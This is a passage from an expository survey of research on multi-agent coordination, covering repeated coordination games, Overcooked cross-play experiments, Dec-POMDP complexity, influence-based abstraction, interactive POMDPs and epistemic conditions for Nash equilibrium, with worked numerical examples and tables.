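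Partners who move simultaneously can stay stuck in a worse equilibrium, but taking turns can prevent this. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) studies two players who alternate moves in a repeated coordination game. If both are patient enough, every perfect equilibrium, in which each player would respond well to anything that might happen, gives them the best possible payoff. Someone who controls the timing can use this result. *On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design* (2024) gives the example of setting different redemption dates for investors, so that those who choose later can see what the others did.

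Agents who have to move at the same time may still succeed if they get several attempts. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) describes a "wait-or-move" rule for two players who can see each other's past choices. In the side-of-the-road game, a driver who fails to match the other keeps her previous choice half the time and otherwise switches to the other driver's. If both follow this rule, each round has a 1 in 2 chance that exactly one of them switches, which makes them match. They need two rounds on average, and the chance that they still haven't matched after seven is 1 in 128.

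But the drivers also have to agree on the rule. If both instead always switched to the other's last choice, they would swap sides forever. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) calls this a meta-coordination problem, in which the players have to choose the same protocol. Repeated attempts also don't help when one failure is final, as in a collision.

An agent can sometimes avoid situations that require a simultaneous choice. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier extends a standard planning method to track how far the agents have got in coordinating, as well as the state of the world. The agent can then weigh whether to enter such a situation. If two agents have no convention yet and would succeed half the time at a joint task worth 1, the agent should prefer a separate task that earns 0.8 for certain. Once they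 have a convention, the joint task becomes the better choice.

Watching helps less when agents have different information about the world. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) describes a moment when both players ought to choose "out". Only one of them knows this, and that player can't be sure the other will choose "out", so their best option is for both to choose "in". Seeing all of a partner's past moves wouldn't solve this unless a player could infer from them what the partner knew.

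### What the "know nothing" result assumes

The result for Coordination Ring holds under conditions that rarely apply outside a small simulation. Both cooks see everything, and the task lasts 11 steps, less time than a soup takes to cook in Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked.

The result also covers only sensible partners. In Coordination Ring, Schelling Point and Cramped, Lauffer and colleagues considered only partners whose policies form part of a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, where no player could gain by changing policy at any state, including states reached only after a mistake. Their claim that a cook can respond well whatever strategy its partner chooses applies only to strategies of this kind.

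A small example shows what can go wrong with other partners. An agent holding an onion can cook it alone for 1 point, or leave it on a counter for a partner who is standing next to the pot. If the partner uses the onion, the pair earns 2 points, and if the partner ignores it, the pair earns nothing. The partner can see the counter, and they never move at the same time. Any partner who acts sensibly at that point will pick up the onion, so sensible partners form one class, and the agent should always pass them the onion.

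Now suppose that some partners ignore anything left on a counter. The best response to them is to cook alone, so there are two classes of partner. The agent can't tell them apart in time by watching, because the partner chooses after the agent has let go of the onion. If a quarter of partners ignore the counter, passing the onion earns 1.5 on average, which is still better than cooking alone. An agent that knew its partner's policy would earn 1.75, so the value of partner information has risen from zero to 0.25.

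The weaker assumption that each partner is a best response to *some* agent would not restore the result. It would still allow a policy that ignores the counter, because that policy is a best response to an agent that always cooks alone and never puts anything there.

### Trained agents can fail where watching should be enough

Lauffer and colleagues' results apply to an agent that can work out the best action in any state. Gessler and colleagues studied agents that had learned to play by trial and error. For each of five standard Overcooked kitchens, they trained ten agents separately using *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. They then tested the agents in *cross-play*, with partners the agents had not trained with.

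They also trained a second group of agents, which started their practice games from a wider range of situations, taken from games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself, so the agents could not develop conventions with one another.

| Kitchen | Score with a copy | Score with others | Score with others after wider practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
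| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The ordinary agents lost the most in Coordination Ring, where Lauffer and colleagues found that an agent doesn't need to know anything about its partner. The same agents lost almost nothing in Cramped Room, although the version that Lauffer and colleagues analysed has two classes. The training games are longer than the ones they analysed and have different recipes, but the number of classes still seems a poor guide to how trained agents will do with new partners.

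Wider practice recovered most of the lost points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents had failed mainly because new partners put them in situations they had never seen, for example by moving differently or at another pace. This explanation may be incomplete for Coordination Ring, where even after wider practice, agents scored 269 with copies of themselves, 71 more than with others.

A toy problem in the same paper isolates this kind of failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to guess the animal from the light bulb that comes on. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy, unlike in the signalling game. But agents trained in self-play learned the meaning of only the bulbs their own partner tended to light, and failed with other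 partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which agents see only nearby squares and only one of them sees the recipe. In one kitchen, the informed agent can reveal the recipe by pressing a button, but doing so loses points. Pairs trained together avoided this penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 together and −55 with others, and wider practice raised their score with others only to −17. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) found in the same kitchen that separately trained agents tended to be either highly compatible or incompatible, as one would expect if they had settled on different codes. Training agents not to depend on arbitrary differences between equally good policies raised their average score with others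 from 6.74 to 15.8.

Watching worked better in a kitchen where the uninformed cook could learn the recipe from the ingredients its partner put in the pot. Even a stranger can learn something about the recipe from an onion in the pot, whereas an onion on the middle counter is informative only to a partner who knows the code. After wider practice, agents' scores with other partners rose from 36 to 112, compared with 170 when they played with copies of themselves. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses this kitchen to test whether agents coordinate better if they can also see what their partner is attending to. The agents share their attention only over the area that the receiving cook can already see, so that it doesn't reveal the recipe.

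### How far does the method reach?

Lauffer and colleagues compared their method with a planner that Szer and Charpillet published in 2006, which also computes best responses in Dec-POMDPs. On Locked-in, the older planner hit a 30-minute time limit on anything longer than two steps. The new method analysed all seven steps of the version with the blocked view. It saves time by considering one partner policy per class and choosing only the agent's next action at each step, whereas the older planner compares complete policies for the rest of the task.

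Even so, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of actions and steps. With three actions and seven steps, each cook in Locked-in has 3^7, or 2,187, possible action sequences, which makes about 4.8 million pairs. With six actions and 11 steps, as in Coordination Ring, there would be about 10^17 pairs. Lauffer and colleagues could analyse Coordination Ring because its cooks see everything, so they could work through the possible states and ignore how the cooks had reached them. A robot that made ten decisions a second would take 11 steps in just over a second, and it would rarely see everything around it.

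Lauffer and colleagues left approximations for larger tasks to future work. Some later methods avoid computing the classes. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, train an agent to infer from a partner's behaviour which of a small set of policies to follow. Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, study teams of robots that plan their movements together. They treat coordination as a range, from each robot choosing only what is best for itself to the robots jointly optimising a shared goal, and ask when closer coordination is worth the communication it requires.

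## When does the structure of a task let agents ignore each other?

Two robots that clean different floors of a building can't watch each other, but they don't need to, because neither robot's actions change what the other should do next. At the other extreme, one cook in Locked-in has to add an onion exactly one step after the other adds a tomato. Most teams fall somewhere in between, so what an agent needs to know about its partners depends on where their work overlaps.

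### The cost of the general case

Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP with a finite number of steps is *NEXP-complete*, even for two agents. This makes it one of the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, and finding an approximately optimal policy is just as hard in the worst case. By contrast, a single agent that sees the whole state can find its best policy in polynomial time.

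Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, trace the difficulty of decentralized control to memory. Each agent has to prepare an action for every sequence of observations it might make, because any sequence could contain information about the rest of the world, including its partners. They then ask which features of a task would make that information useless.

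In their example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. The robots can't see each other, and their moves sometimes fail. The task has *independent transitions*, because each robot's actions affect only its own location. It would lose this property if both robots could push the same obstacle from opposite sides. The task also has *independent observations*, because what a robot sees depends only on its own location and actions. The observations would no longer be independent if one robot carried a torch that lit up the other's surroundings.

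Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if a task has both properties, and the agents' observations together reveal the complete state, each agent knows its own part of the state exactly and can forget how it got there. A robot on a grid of 100 squares with ten steps left then needs a table of at most 1,000 entries, one action for each square and time. The planning problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard because the robots' tables have to suit each other.

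Two robots can meet easily if there is only one meeting place, such as the lander that brought them, and every move carries the same penalty. Each robot then takes its own quickest route. It has to know where the meeting place is, but a model of how its partner travels would not help it. With several possible meeting places, the robots can plan a pair of routes to each one in advance and choose the best pair. This works as long as neither robot could gain by switching to another meeting place on the way.

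| How the agents affect each other | Difficulty of finding the best joint policy | What an agent needs to know about its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Polynomial time | Nothing |
| They share one goal, and all actions cost the same | Polynomial time | The goal |
| Only through the team's reward | NP-complete | The chance of each event that affects their joint reward |
| In any way | NEXP-complete | Possibly its whole policy |

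The first three rows assume independent transitions and observations, and agents that can see their own part of the state.

### Agents that meet only in the reward

The cleaning robots belong in the top row if the team's reward is the area that one robot cleans plus the area that the other cleans. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues note in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* that such a task splits into two single-agent problems. They focus on Mars rovers that explore separate areas and can't communicate, but whose discoveries can be worth more or less together than separately. Pictures of two sides of a rock may be worth more as a pair, while a second spectrometer reading of the same rock adds little.

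In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) give an example with three rovers and seven sites. Some sites are within reach of two rovers, and each of the others is within reach of only one.

| Site | Rovers that can reach it | Value if one collects data | Value if both do | Bonus or penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
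| Site 2 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| Site 4 | 1 and 3 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| Site 5 | 2 and 3 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Let x be the probability that rover 2 collects data at site 2, and y the probability that rover 3 collects data at site 4. Rover 1 adds 5 + 5x to the team's expected total if it collects at site 2, and 9 − 9y if it collects at site 4. To choose between these sites, rover 1 needs to know only these two probabilities, not the order in which its partners visit sites, how they manage their batteries or what they do elsewhere.

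Suppose rover 1 has time for only one site. Instead of visiting the shared site, it could collect data worth 6 at site 1, which no other rover can reach. Becker and colleagues' algorithm starts with the extreme cases, in which each partner is certain either to collect data at the shared site or not to.

| x | y | Site 1 adds | Site 2 adds | Site 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | **9** |
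| 0 | 1 | **6** | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | **10** | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | **10** | 0 |

On a graph with x and y as its horizontal axes, the value of each policy forms a plane. A policy that is best at every corner of a region is therefore best everywhere inside it, so the algorithm only has to look for new policies where the best planes found so far cross. In this example, all three planes cross at x = 0.2 and y = 1/3, and two of them cross at each of three points on the edge of the graph. Rover 1 has no other policy that does better at any of these four points, so the search ends, and one of these three policies is best whatever its partners do.

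The algorithm then uses this set, called the *optimal coverage set*, to find the best joint policy. With two agents, it computes the partner's best response to each policy in the set and keeps the pair with the highest total reward. A simpler method would let the agents take turns choosing a best response until neither could improve the result by changing its own policy, but it could stop at an equilibrium that is not the best one.

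Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers and five sites each. Each rover had 50 possible local states and could collect or skip in each one, so it had about 10^15 possible policies. They ran every problem with two, three and four shared sites, and gave up on any whose coverage set exceeded 600 policies.

| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average coverage set in solved problems |
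|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 policies |
| 3 | 79% | 217 policies |
| 4 | 76% | 230 policies |

With four shared sites, the quickest problem took about 1.5 seconds on a computer of the time and the slowest took about four hours. Searching through all the policies would not have solved any of them in the time available. Most of the algorithm's work was proving that no better policy existed. After checking 1,000 crossing points, it had already found the best joint policy in 88% of the four-site problems and was within 1% of the optimum in the rest, but it had to check an average of 18 million points to finish.

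The computation required grows exponentially with the number of shared events, so the method suits partners whose work overlaps in only a few places. But an agent has to consider additional probabilities for a partner only if the two share an event.

The coverage set also shows when information about a partner would be useful. If x is 0.1 and y is 0.5, rover 1 should go to site 1. A message from rover 2 would change that only if it raised x above 0.2. Becker and colleagues suggest using such thresholds to decide when agents should communicate.

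### Partners who change the agent's situation

A waiter can't serve a dish until the cook has finished it, so the cook affects the waiter's situation as well as their joint reward. But the waiter may only need to know how long the food will take, not how the cook prepares it, as Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) point out in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*. They develop this idea into a method called *influence-based abstraction*, which replaces everything outside the agent's own part of the task with a set of probabilities.

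They illustrate it with House Search, in which two robots look for a target, such as a remote control, in a house with several rooms. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room. Moving uses energy and sometimes fails. A robot in the same room as the target has some chance of detecting it, and both robots learn immediately when either detects it.

The method begins with a *local model*, the set of variables the agent will keep track of. It must include every variable that directly affects the agent's observations or reward. For the second robot, Oliehoek and colleagues include its own location, the target's location, and whether either robot has found the target. The robot can't see where the target is, but it can assign a probability to each room.

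The next step is to identify the *sources of influence*, which are outside variables or actions that directly affect something in the local model. The only source here is the first robot's location, which affects whether the pair finds the target. The first robot's plans and observations matter to the second robot only because they affect that location.

To predict a source, such as the first robot's location, the agent may have to remember part of its own history. If the target has been in the kitchen all along and neither robot has found it, the first robot probably hasn't spent much time there. The second robot therefore has to remember, for each step, the target's location, its own location, and whether either robot had found the target. Given these, nothing else it has done or seen would improve its prediction. Oliehoek and colleagues show how to check this from a diagram of which variables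 affect which.

The *influence* on the agent consists of the probabilities of the sources at each step, given the remembered history. The agent uses them to predict its own next situation:

P(x′ | x, a, D) = Σ P(x′ | x, a, u) × I(u | D), summed over u.

Here x is the current local state, a the agent's action, D the remembered history, u a possible value of the sources, I(u | D) the influence, and x′ the next local state. Suppose the target is in the kitchen and the second robot is elsewhere. If the first robot is in the kitchen with probability 0.3 and would detect the target there half the time, the pair has a 0.15 chance of finding it at the next step.

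The *influence-augmented local model* is the local model with the remembered history and these probabilities added. It is an ordinary planning problem for one agent and no longer includes the first robot. For Becker and colleagues' rovers, the influence consists only of the event probabilities.

### Why the smaller model loses nothing

Oliehoek and colleagues compare the smaller model with a full one, in which the agent tracks the whole environment and everything its partner might have done and seen. They prove that the best policy in the smaller model gets exactly as much reward as the best policy in the full one.

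The main step is to show that both models make the same predictions about the agent's next local state, whatever the agent has experienced. The full model predicts this state by averaging over everything outside the local model. But the outside world affects the local state only through the sources, and the remembered history contains everything in the agent's experience that helps to predict them. The remaining details therefore cancel out of the average.

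The agent's observations and rewards depend only on its local state and its own actions, so these also match in the two models. The proof then works backwards from the last step, like Lauffer and colleagues' method. At the last step, the value of an action is its immediate reward, which is the same in both models. At any earlier step, it is the immediate reward plus the value of what could follow, weighted by the probability of each observation. The reward and the probabilities are the same in both models, and so are the later values, by the previous steps of the proof, so the value of the action must also be the same.

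The theorem applies to any fixed partner policy, including a rule for learning from experience or reacting to the agent. If the partner reacts to the agent's actions, the agent may have to include its own past actions in the history it remembers.

### A gate and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a gate, which a partner may have opened, or make a detour. The short route earns a reward of 8 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut, and the detour always earns 5. If the gate is open with probability q, the short route earns 8q on average, so it is better when q is above 5/8.

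The partner might open the gate on dry days, after finishing its own deliveries, or at random. If the robot has no information about which days those are, it can reduce the partner's whole policy to q without losing anything. To choose a route, it only needs to know whether q is above or below 0.625.

| q | Going to the gate earns | Best choice | Best choice earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 | Detour | 5 |
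| 0.625 | 5 | Either | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | Gate | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | Gate | 7.2 |

Partners with q = 0.7 and q = 0.9 have different influences, but they are in the same strategic equivalence class because the robot has the same best response to both. Two partners with the same influence are always in the same class, because they leave the agent with the same local problem and so the same best responses. Influence is therefore a finer summary than the class.

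As in the game between X and Y, the class may not be enough when the robot is unsure which partner it has. If it knows q for each possible partner, it can average those values. For example, if q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4, the average is 0.65, so the robot should go to the gate.

Knowing q also helps when the robot's own payoffs change. If the detour's payoff rises to 6, the gate is worth trying only when q is above 0.75. A robot that knows q is 0.7 can switch to the detour immediately, while one that knows only that the gate used to be the better choice can't tell whether it still is.

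A single probability may not be enough in a slightly more complex task. If the partner is more likely to open the gate when it sees the robot waiting, the robot needs one probability for when it waits and another for when it doesn't. If the route has two gates and each is open half the time, the robot also needs to know how often both are open at once. If they always open together, the route is clear half the time, but if exactly one is open at any time, the route is never clear.

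### Can influence be as hard to compute as the full problem?

To compute the influence exactly, a planner may have to work through everything the partner could have done and seen, which is the work the method was supposed to avoid. Oliehoek and colleagues accept this objection, and they count the states in two tasks to show how much the savings vary.

In one task, a satellite can send a route plan to a rover on Mars. The rover tracks its own location and whether the plan has arrived. The only history it has to remember is when the plan arrived, if it has. Suppose there are 100 locations, and the satellite can read its battery level exactly, out of 10 possible levels. At step 5, the formulas for model size give 6.4 billion states for the full model and 700 for the local one.

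To compute the influence, the planner still has to track about 32 million combinations of the satellite's battery level and history. This part of the problem remains exponential, but the planner can solve it separately instead of multiplying it by the number of places the rover could be. The planner can also reuse the result if the rover's own task changes in a way that leaves the influence the same.

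House Search is much less favourable to the local model, because the robot has to remember so much. With 10 rooms, the full model has about 82 billion states at step 4, and the local model has 320 billion. The local model becomes smaller only with further assumptions, such as a target that stays put and moves that never fail. It then has 15,360 states, against about 3.1 million for the full model under similar assumptions, but computing the influence still takes on the order of 6.6 million operations.

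You can't reliably judge how easily one agent can ignore another by counting the links between them. Both tasks have a single source of influence, but the rover can summarise its history as one arrival time, while the searching robot has to remember a sequence of places.

Some of the difficulty comes from letting the partner follow any policy at all. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that just writing down such a policy can take an exponential amount of space. If the satellite followed a simple controller with five internal states, the planner would have to track only 50 combinations of controller state and battery level, instead of 32 million.

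An agent can also estimate the influence from experience. After 100 visits to the gate, the delivery robot could estimate q to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, without knowing why the partner opened the gate. That would be precise enough if q were 0.9 but not if it were 0.65.

### What does an approximate influence cost?

Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an inaccurate influence. Their result covers agents that can see their whole local state:

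loss ≤ 2 × h² × R × ε.

Here h is the number of steps, R is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and ε is the error in the influence. Each step and remembered history has its own sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of the sources, and ε is the largest of these sums.

Suppose the delivery robot thinks q is 0.7 when it is really 0.6. Its estimates of the chances that the gate is open and that it is shut are each off by 0.1, so ε is 0.2. If the robot chooses a route in one step and collects its payoff in the next, the bound on its loss is 2 × 2² × 8 × 0.2, or 12.8. This bound is no help because the robot can't earn more than 8. Its actual loss is only 0.2, since it goes to the gate and earns 4.8 on average, when it would have earned 5 by taking the detour. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 1, the robot's estimate of q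 would have to be within 0.008 of the truth.

The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Congeduti and colleagues derive a second version that measures error by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Neural networks that predict probabilities usually train by minimising *cross-entropy*, which differs from KL divergence only by an amount the network can't change. Training therefore reduces KL divergence too, and if that reached zero for every history, so would the agent's loss. In practice, training reduces the average error, but the bound depends on the worst one, so a network could do well on average and still be badly wrong about a rare history.

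Congeduti and colleagues tested whether the average error is informative anyway. They simulated each complete task while the agent acted at random and its partners followed fixed policies. They then trained a neural network with memory to predict the sources from the agent's history, and built a local model from the predictions. Finally, they computed the best policy in that model and tested the policy in the complete task.

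They used three tasks:

- **Rover and satellite:** the network predicts whether the satellite will send a plan.
- **Traffic lights:** the agent controls one of four junctions and sees only the small area around it. To keep queues short, it has to predict whether cars will arrive from the east and the north. Cars that leave its junction can come back later by another road, so its own past choices can affect what arrives.
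- **Firefighting:** two agents protect a row of three houses. Each can fight fires at two of them, so they share the house in the middle.

In all three tasks, the agent earned more as the network's predictions improved. The rover's policy was very close to optimal after six passes through the training data, about when the predictions stopped improving much. The average error was therefore a better guide to performance than the worst-case bound would suggest, at least in these small tasks. But all the partners followed fixed policies, and a network trained on them could give the wrong probabilities if they changed their behaviour.

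Some teams can do well with much cruder estimates. Oliehoek and colleagues describe transfer planning, which divides a large team's task into smaller ones with fewer agents and solves each while ignoring the actual influence of the rest of the team. To check the results, researchers calculated an upper limit on the value of any plan by assuming that each part of the team gets the most helpful influence possible from the rest. In some tasks with more than 50 agents, transfer planning came so close to this limit that its plans were essentially optimal.

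## How deeply should an agent reason about a partner's mind?

The delivery robot could estimate how often the gate was open by visiting it a hundred times. An agent that has never watched its partner can't do this, but it may be able to predict what the partner will do from what the partner wants and believes. This is harder when the partner's best choice depends on the agent's, because the agent then has to work out what the partner expects it to do, while the partner may be reasoning about the agent in the same way.

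*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) illustrates this regress with two friends, Agnes and Bertram, who are climbing a mountain by different routes. They plan to sleep at the top, or in a hut at the base if the weather turns bad. Each carries half the equipment, so they must end up in the same place. Both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it. Bertram texts Agnes to meet at the base and, because the network is unreliable, asks her to confirm. She does, but she can't tell whether her confirmation arrived. If it didn't, Bertram might go to the top so that she isn't left there alone, which gives her a reason to go there too.

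Sending more messages doesn't help, because no number of delivered messages would make the base a safe choice. Suppose some number would, and let n be the smallest such number. The sender of the nth message can't tell whether it arrived, so they have to allow for the possibility that only n − 1 did, which isn't enough. So n messages aren't enough either, which contradicts the assumption.

Bolander and colleagues call a fact *shared knowledge* to depth one if everyone knows it, to depth two if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Messages can deepen the friends' shared knowledge, but they never turn it into common knowledge, which has unlimited depth.

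### Putting the partner's mind into the state

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) turns this kind of reasoning into a planning problem for one agent. It starts from the POMDP, the single-agent version of the Dec-POMDP. The agent can't see the state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. A POMDP treats a partner's actions as chance events in the environment. In the paper's *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, each state combines a state of the physical world with a model of the partner, and the agent assigns a probability to each combination.

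Some of these models only describe a policy, such as choosing every action equally often. Others give the partner beliefs, goals and abilities, and derive its policy by assuming that it acts rationally. The partner's beliefs can include beliefs about the agent's beliefs, and this nesting could continue forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit it to a fixed number of levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats its partner as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about a level-0 partner, a level-2 agent about partners up to level 1, and so on.

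They apply this to a version of the tiger problem in which each agent has its own reward: 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. The partner can't change the agent's reward directly, but it can reset the tiger's position by opening a door. The agent hears growls, which are again 85% accurate, and creaks, which indicate with 90% accuracy whether its partner opened a door and which one.

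Suppose a level-1 agent knows that its partner, like itself, starts with no idea where the tiger is. The agent listens and hears a growl on the left and no creak. It then updates its beliefs in two steps:

1. **Prediction.** A partner with no idea where the tiger is should listen. Whichever side it hears a growl from, it becomes 85% confident that the tiger is there.
2. **Correction.** The growl makes the agent 85% confident that the tiger is on the left. If it is, the partner probably heard it there too. The chance that the partner now favours the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.75.

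Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this agent with a simpler one that treats its partner as noise. With one step left, a partner should open the right-hand door only if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is on the left. If every degree of confidence is equally likely, the partner will open each door 10% of the time and listen 80% of the time. The simpler agent therefore assumes that its partner acts with these frequencies throughout.

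In a one-step game, the two agents do equally well. With two steps, the level-1 agent can expect to earn more, because it knows that its partner behaves differently when the game is about to end. With three, it also benefits from keeping track of what its partner believes. Even if it starts with no idea what its partner thinks, after one growl and no creak it can predict about a 97% chance that the partner will listen again, not 80%, so its own evidence is likely to stay valid. If it hears a creak instead, it knows that the tiger has probably moved and that its partner will need time to listen again. Two new growls from the same side are then enough for it to open the other door.

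Earning this extra reward takes a lot of computation. If the agent considers M models at each level, reasoning at level l means solving on the order of M^l planning problems, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. The cut-off also leaves the agent exposed to partners who reason more deeply than it does. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that raising the cut-off can't fully solve this, because an agent with no cut-off would have to model partners who were modelling it. That leads to a contradiction much like the one used to prove that no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

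### Merging partners who would behave the same way

The number of models also grows during the task. Each time the partner acts and observes something, its beliefs change in a way the agent can't see, so one model turns into several. If an agent starts with 50 models of a partner who hears one of two growls at each step, it could have 100 models after one step and 25,600 after nine.

Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, reduce the number of models by merging those that predict the same behaviour, as Pynadath and Marsella did with their simulated teachers. The planner solves each model to find the partner's policy, keeps one model for each distinct policy, and gives it the combined probability of the models it replaces.

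Zeng and Doshi prove that merging two models of the partner with the same policy leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. The partner's beliefs can affect the agent only through the partner's actions, so the planner can keep either model. The planner adds up the models' probabilities separately for each position of the tiger, because the partner's beliefs are evidence of where the tiger is.

Merging partners that behave the same way is more cautious than merging partners in the same strategic equivalence class, because partners with the same policy are interchangeable even when the agent is unsure which one it faces.

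In Zeng and Doshi's tiger example, the partner might assign a probability of 1%, 5% or 50% to the tiger being on the left. The first two beliefs lead to the same policy. The partner listens, then opens the left-hand door if it hears a growl on the right and listens again if it hears one on the left. With the third belief, the partner also begins by listening. If it hears a growl on the right, it continues exactly as it would with either of the first two beliefs after a growl on the left. Because of these overlaps, the planner needs only three new models instead of the six that three models and two possible growls could have produced.

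Merging made much longer games possible on the same computer:

| Agent's level | Steps | Time without merging | Time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 seconds | 0.47 seconds |
| 1 | 8 | Ran out of memory | 10.5 seconds |
| 1 | 14 | Ran out of memory | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | 3 minutes 24 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 6 | Ran out of memory | 22 minutes |
| 2 | 10 | Ran out of memory | 2 hours 48 minutes |

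The level-2 agent still took over two hours to plan ten steps of a game with two doors. Zeng and Doshi cut this to 17 minutes. They merged all models that predict the same *next* action, which leaves at most one group per action, and skipped solving any model whose beliefs were close to those of one already solved. But this can change the solution. In one case, the merged model allowed for a partner who opened the right-hand door, listened once and then opened a door again, which none of the original partners would have done.

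Other shortcuts reduce different parts of the computation. To tell whether two models are equivalent, a planner normally has to compare complete policies, which grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models* (Zeng, Doshi and colleagues, 2011) compares only the first part of each policy and then checks how far apart the partners' beliefs are at that point. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) tracks a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level, which makes updating easier but does not reduce the number of policies the planner has to consider.

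### What do players have to know to reach an equilibrium?

Planners stop the regress at a level that someone has chosen. Game theorists have asked how far it has to go to guarantee that the players' choices or expectations form a Nash equilibrium. Many assumed that this took common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger had both written along those lines. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), they prove that much less is often enough.

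In the simplest case, each player knows their own payoffs and what the others will do, and is rational, meaning they maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs. Each player's choice is then a best response to the others' choices, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Nobody needs to know anything about anyone else's mind. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each know what the other will do and choose a best response, even though Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is choosing irrationally.

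Usually, players are less sure what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' actions a *conjecture*. In a game with two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know three things, where knowing something means assigning it a probability of 1:

- the payoffs of both players;
- that both players are rational;
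- both players' conjectures.

Colin knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him. So any action he thinks she might choose must be a best response to that conjecture. The same holds for any action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, and the two conjectures form an equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on what either player knows about the other's knowledge.

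An equilibrium in conjectures doesn't guarantee that the players will coordinate. In the side-of-the-road game, two drivers might each think the other equally likely to choose either side, and know this about each other. They meet all the conditions, and their conjectures form the coin-toss equilibrium, but they could still crash.

One person can realistically know another's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. He may not know that she knows.

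With three or more players, two of them can disagree about what a third will do, so there may be no single set of expectations to test. Another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows that agreement isn't enough either. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if their choices match, and otherwise Colin wins. A third player, Matt, can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if they match and nothing otherwise.

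In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin choose independently and are equally likely to pick heads or tails. They match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 to Matt and he should refuse it. But suppose Matt has information that makes him think they will match three times out of four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, and he takes it. All three players still think that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. They are all rational, know one another's conjectures and agree about each player individually, yet their expectations are not an equilibrium. Adding further levels of knowledge doesn't rule this out, because Aumann and Brandenburger can build a similar example for any finite number of levels.

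For three or more players, their theorem therefore requires common knowledge of the conjectures, though the players still only need to know one another's payoffs and rationality. It also requires a *common prior*, which means that the players' beliefs can differ only because they have different information. These conditions guarantee an equilibrium, but players can also reach one when the conditions don't hold, even by accident.

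### Where people stop reasoning

Bolander and colleagues designed a game, the Canteen Dilemma, to test how people handle the difference between shared and common knowledge. Two coworkers arrive at work 10 minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and has to choose between the canteen and their office. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen, and the second best is for both to go to their offices. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office.

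Players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, started with a bonus of $10 and lost part of it in each of ten rounds. After choosing between the canteen and their office, they said how certain they were that their colleague had made the same choice. A player who was very certain lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if their choices differed.

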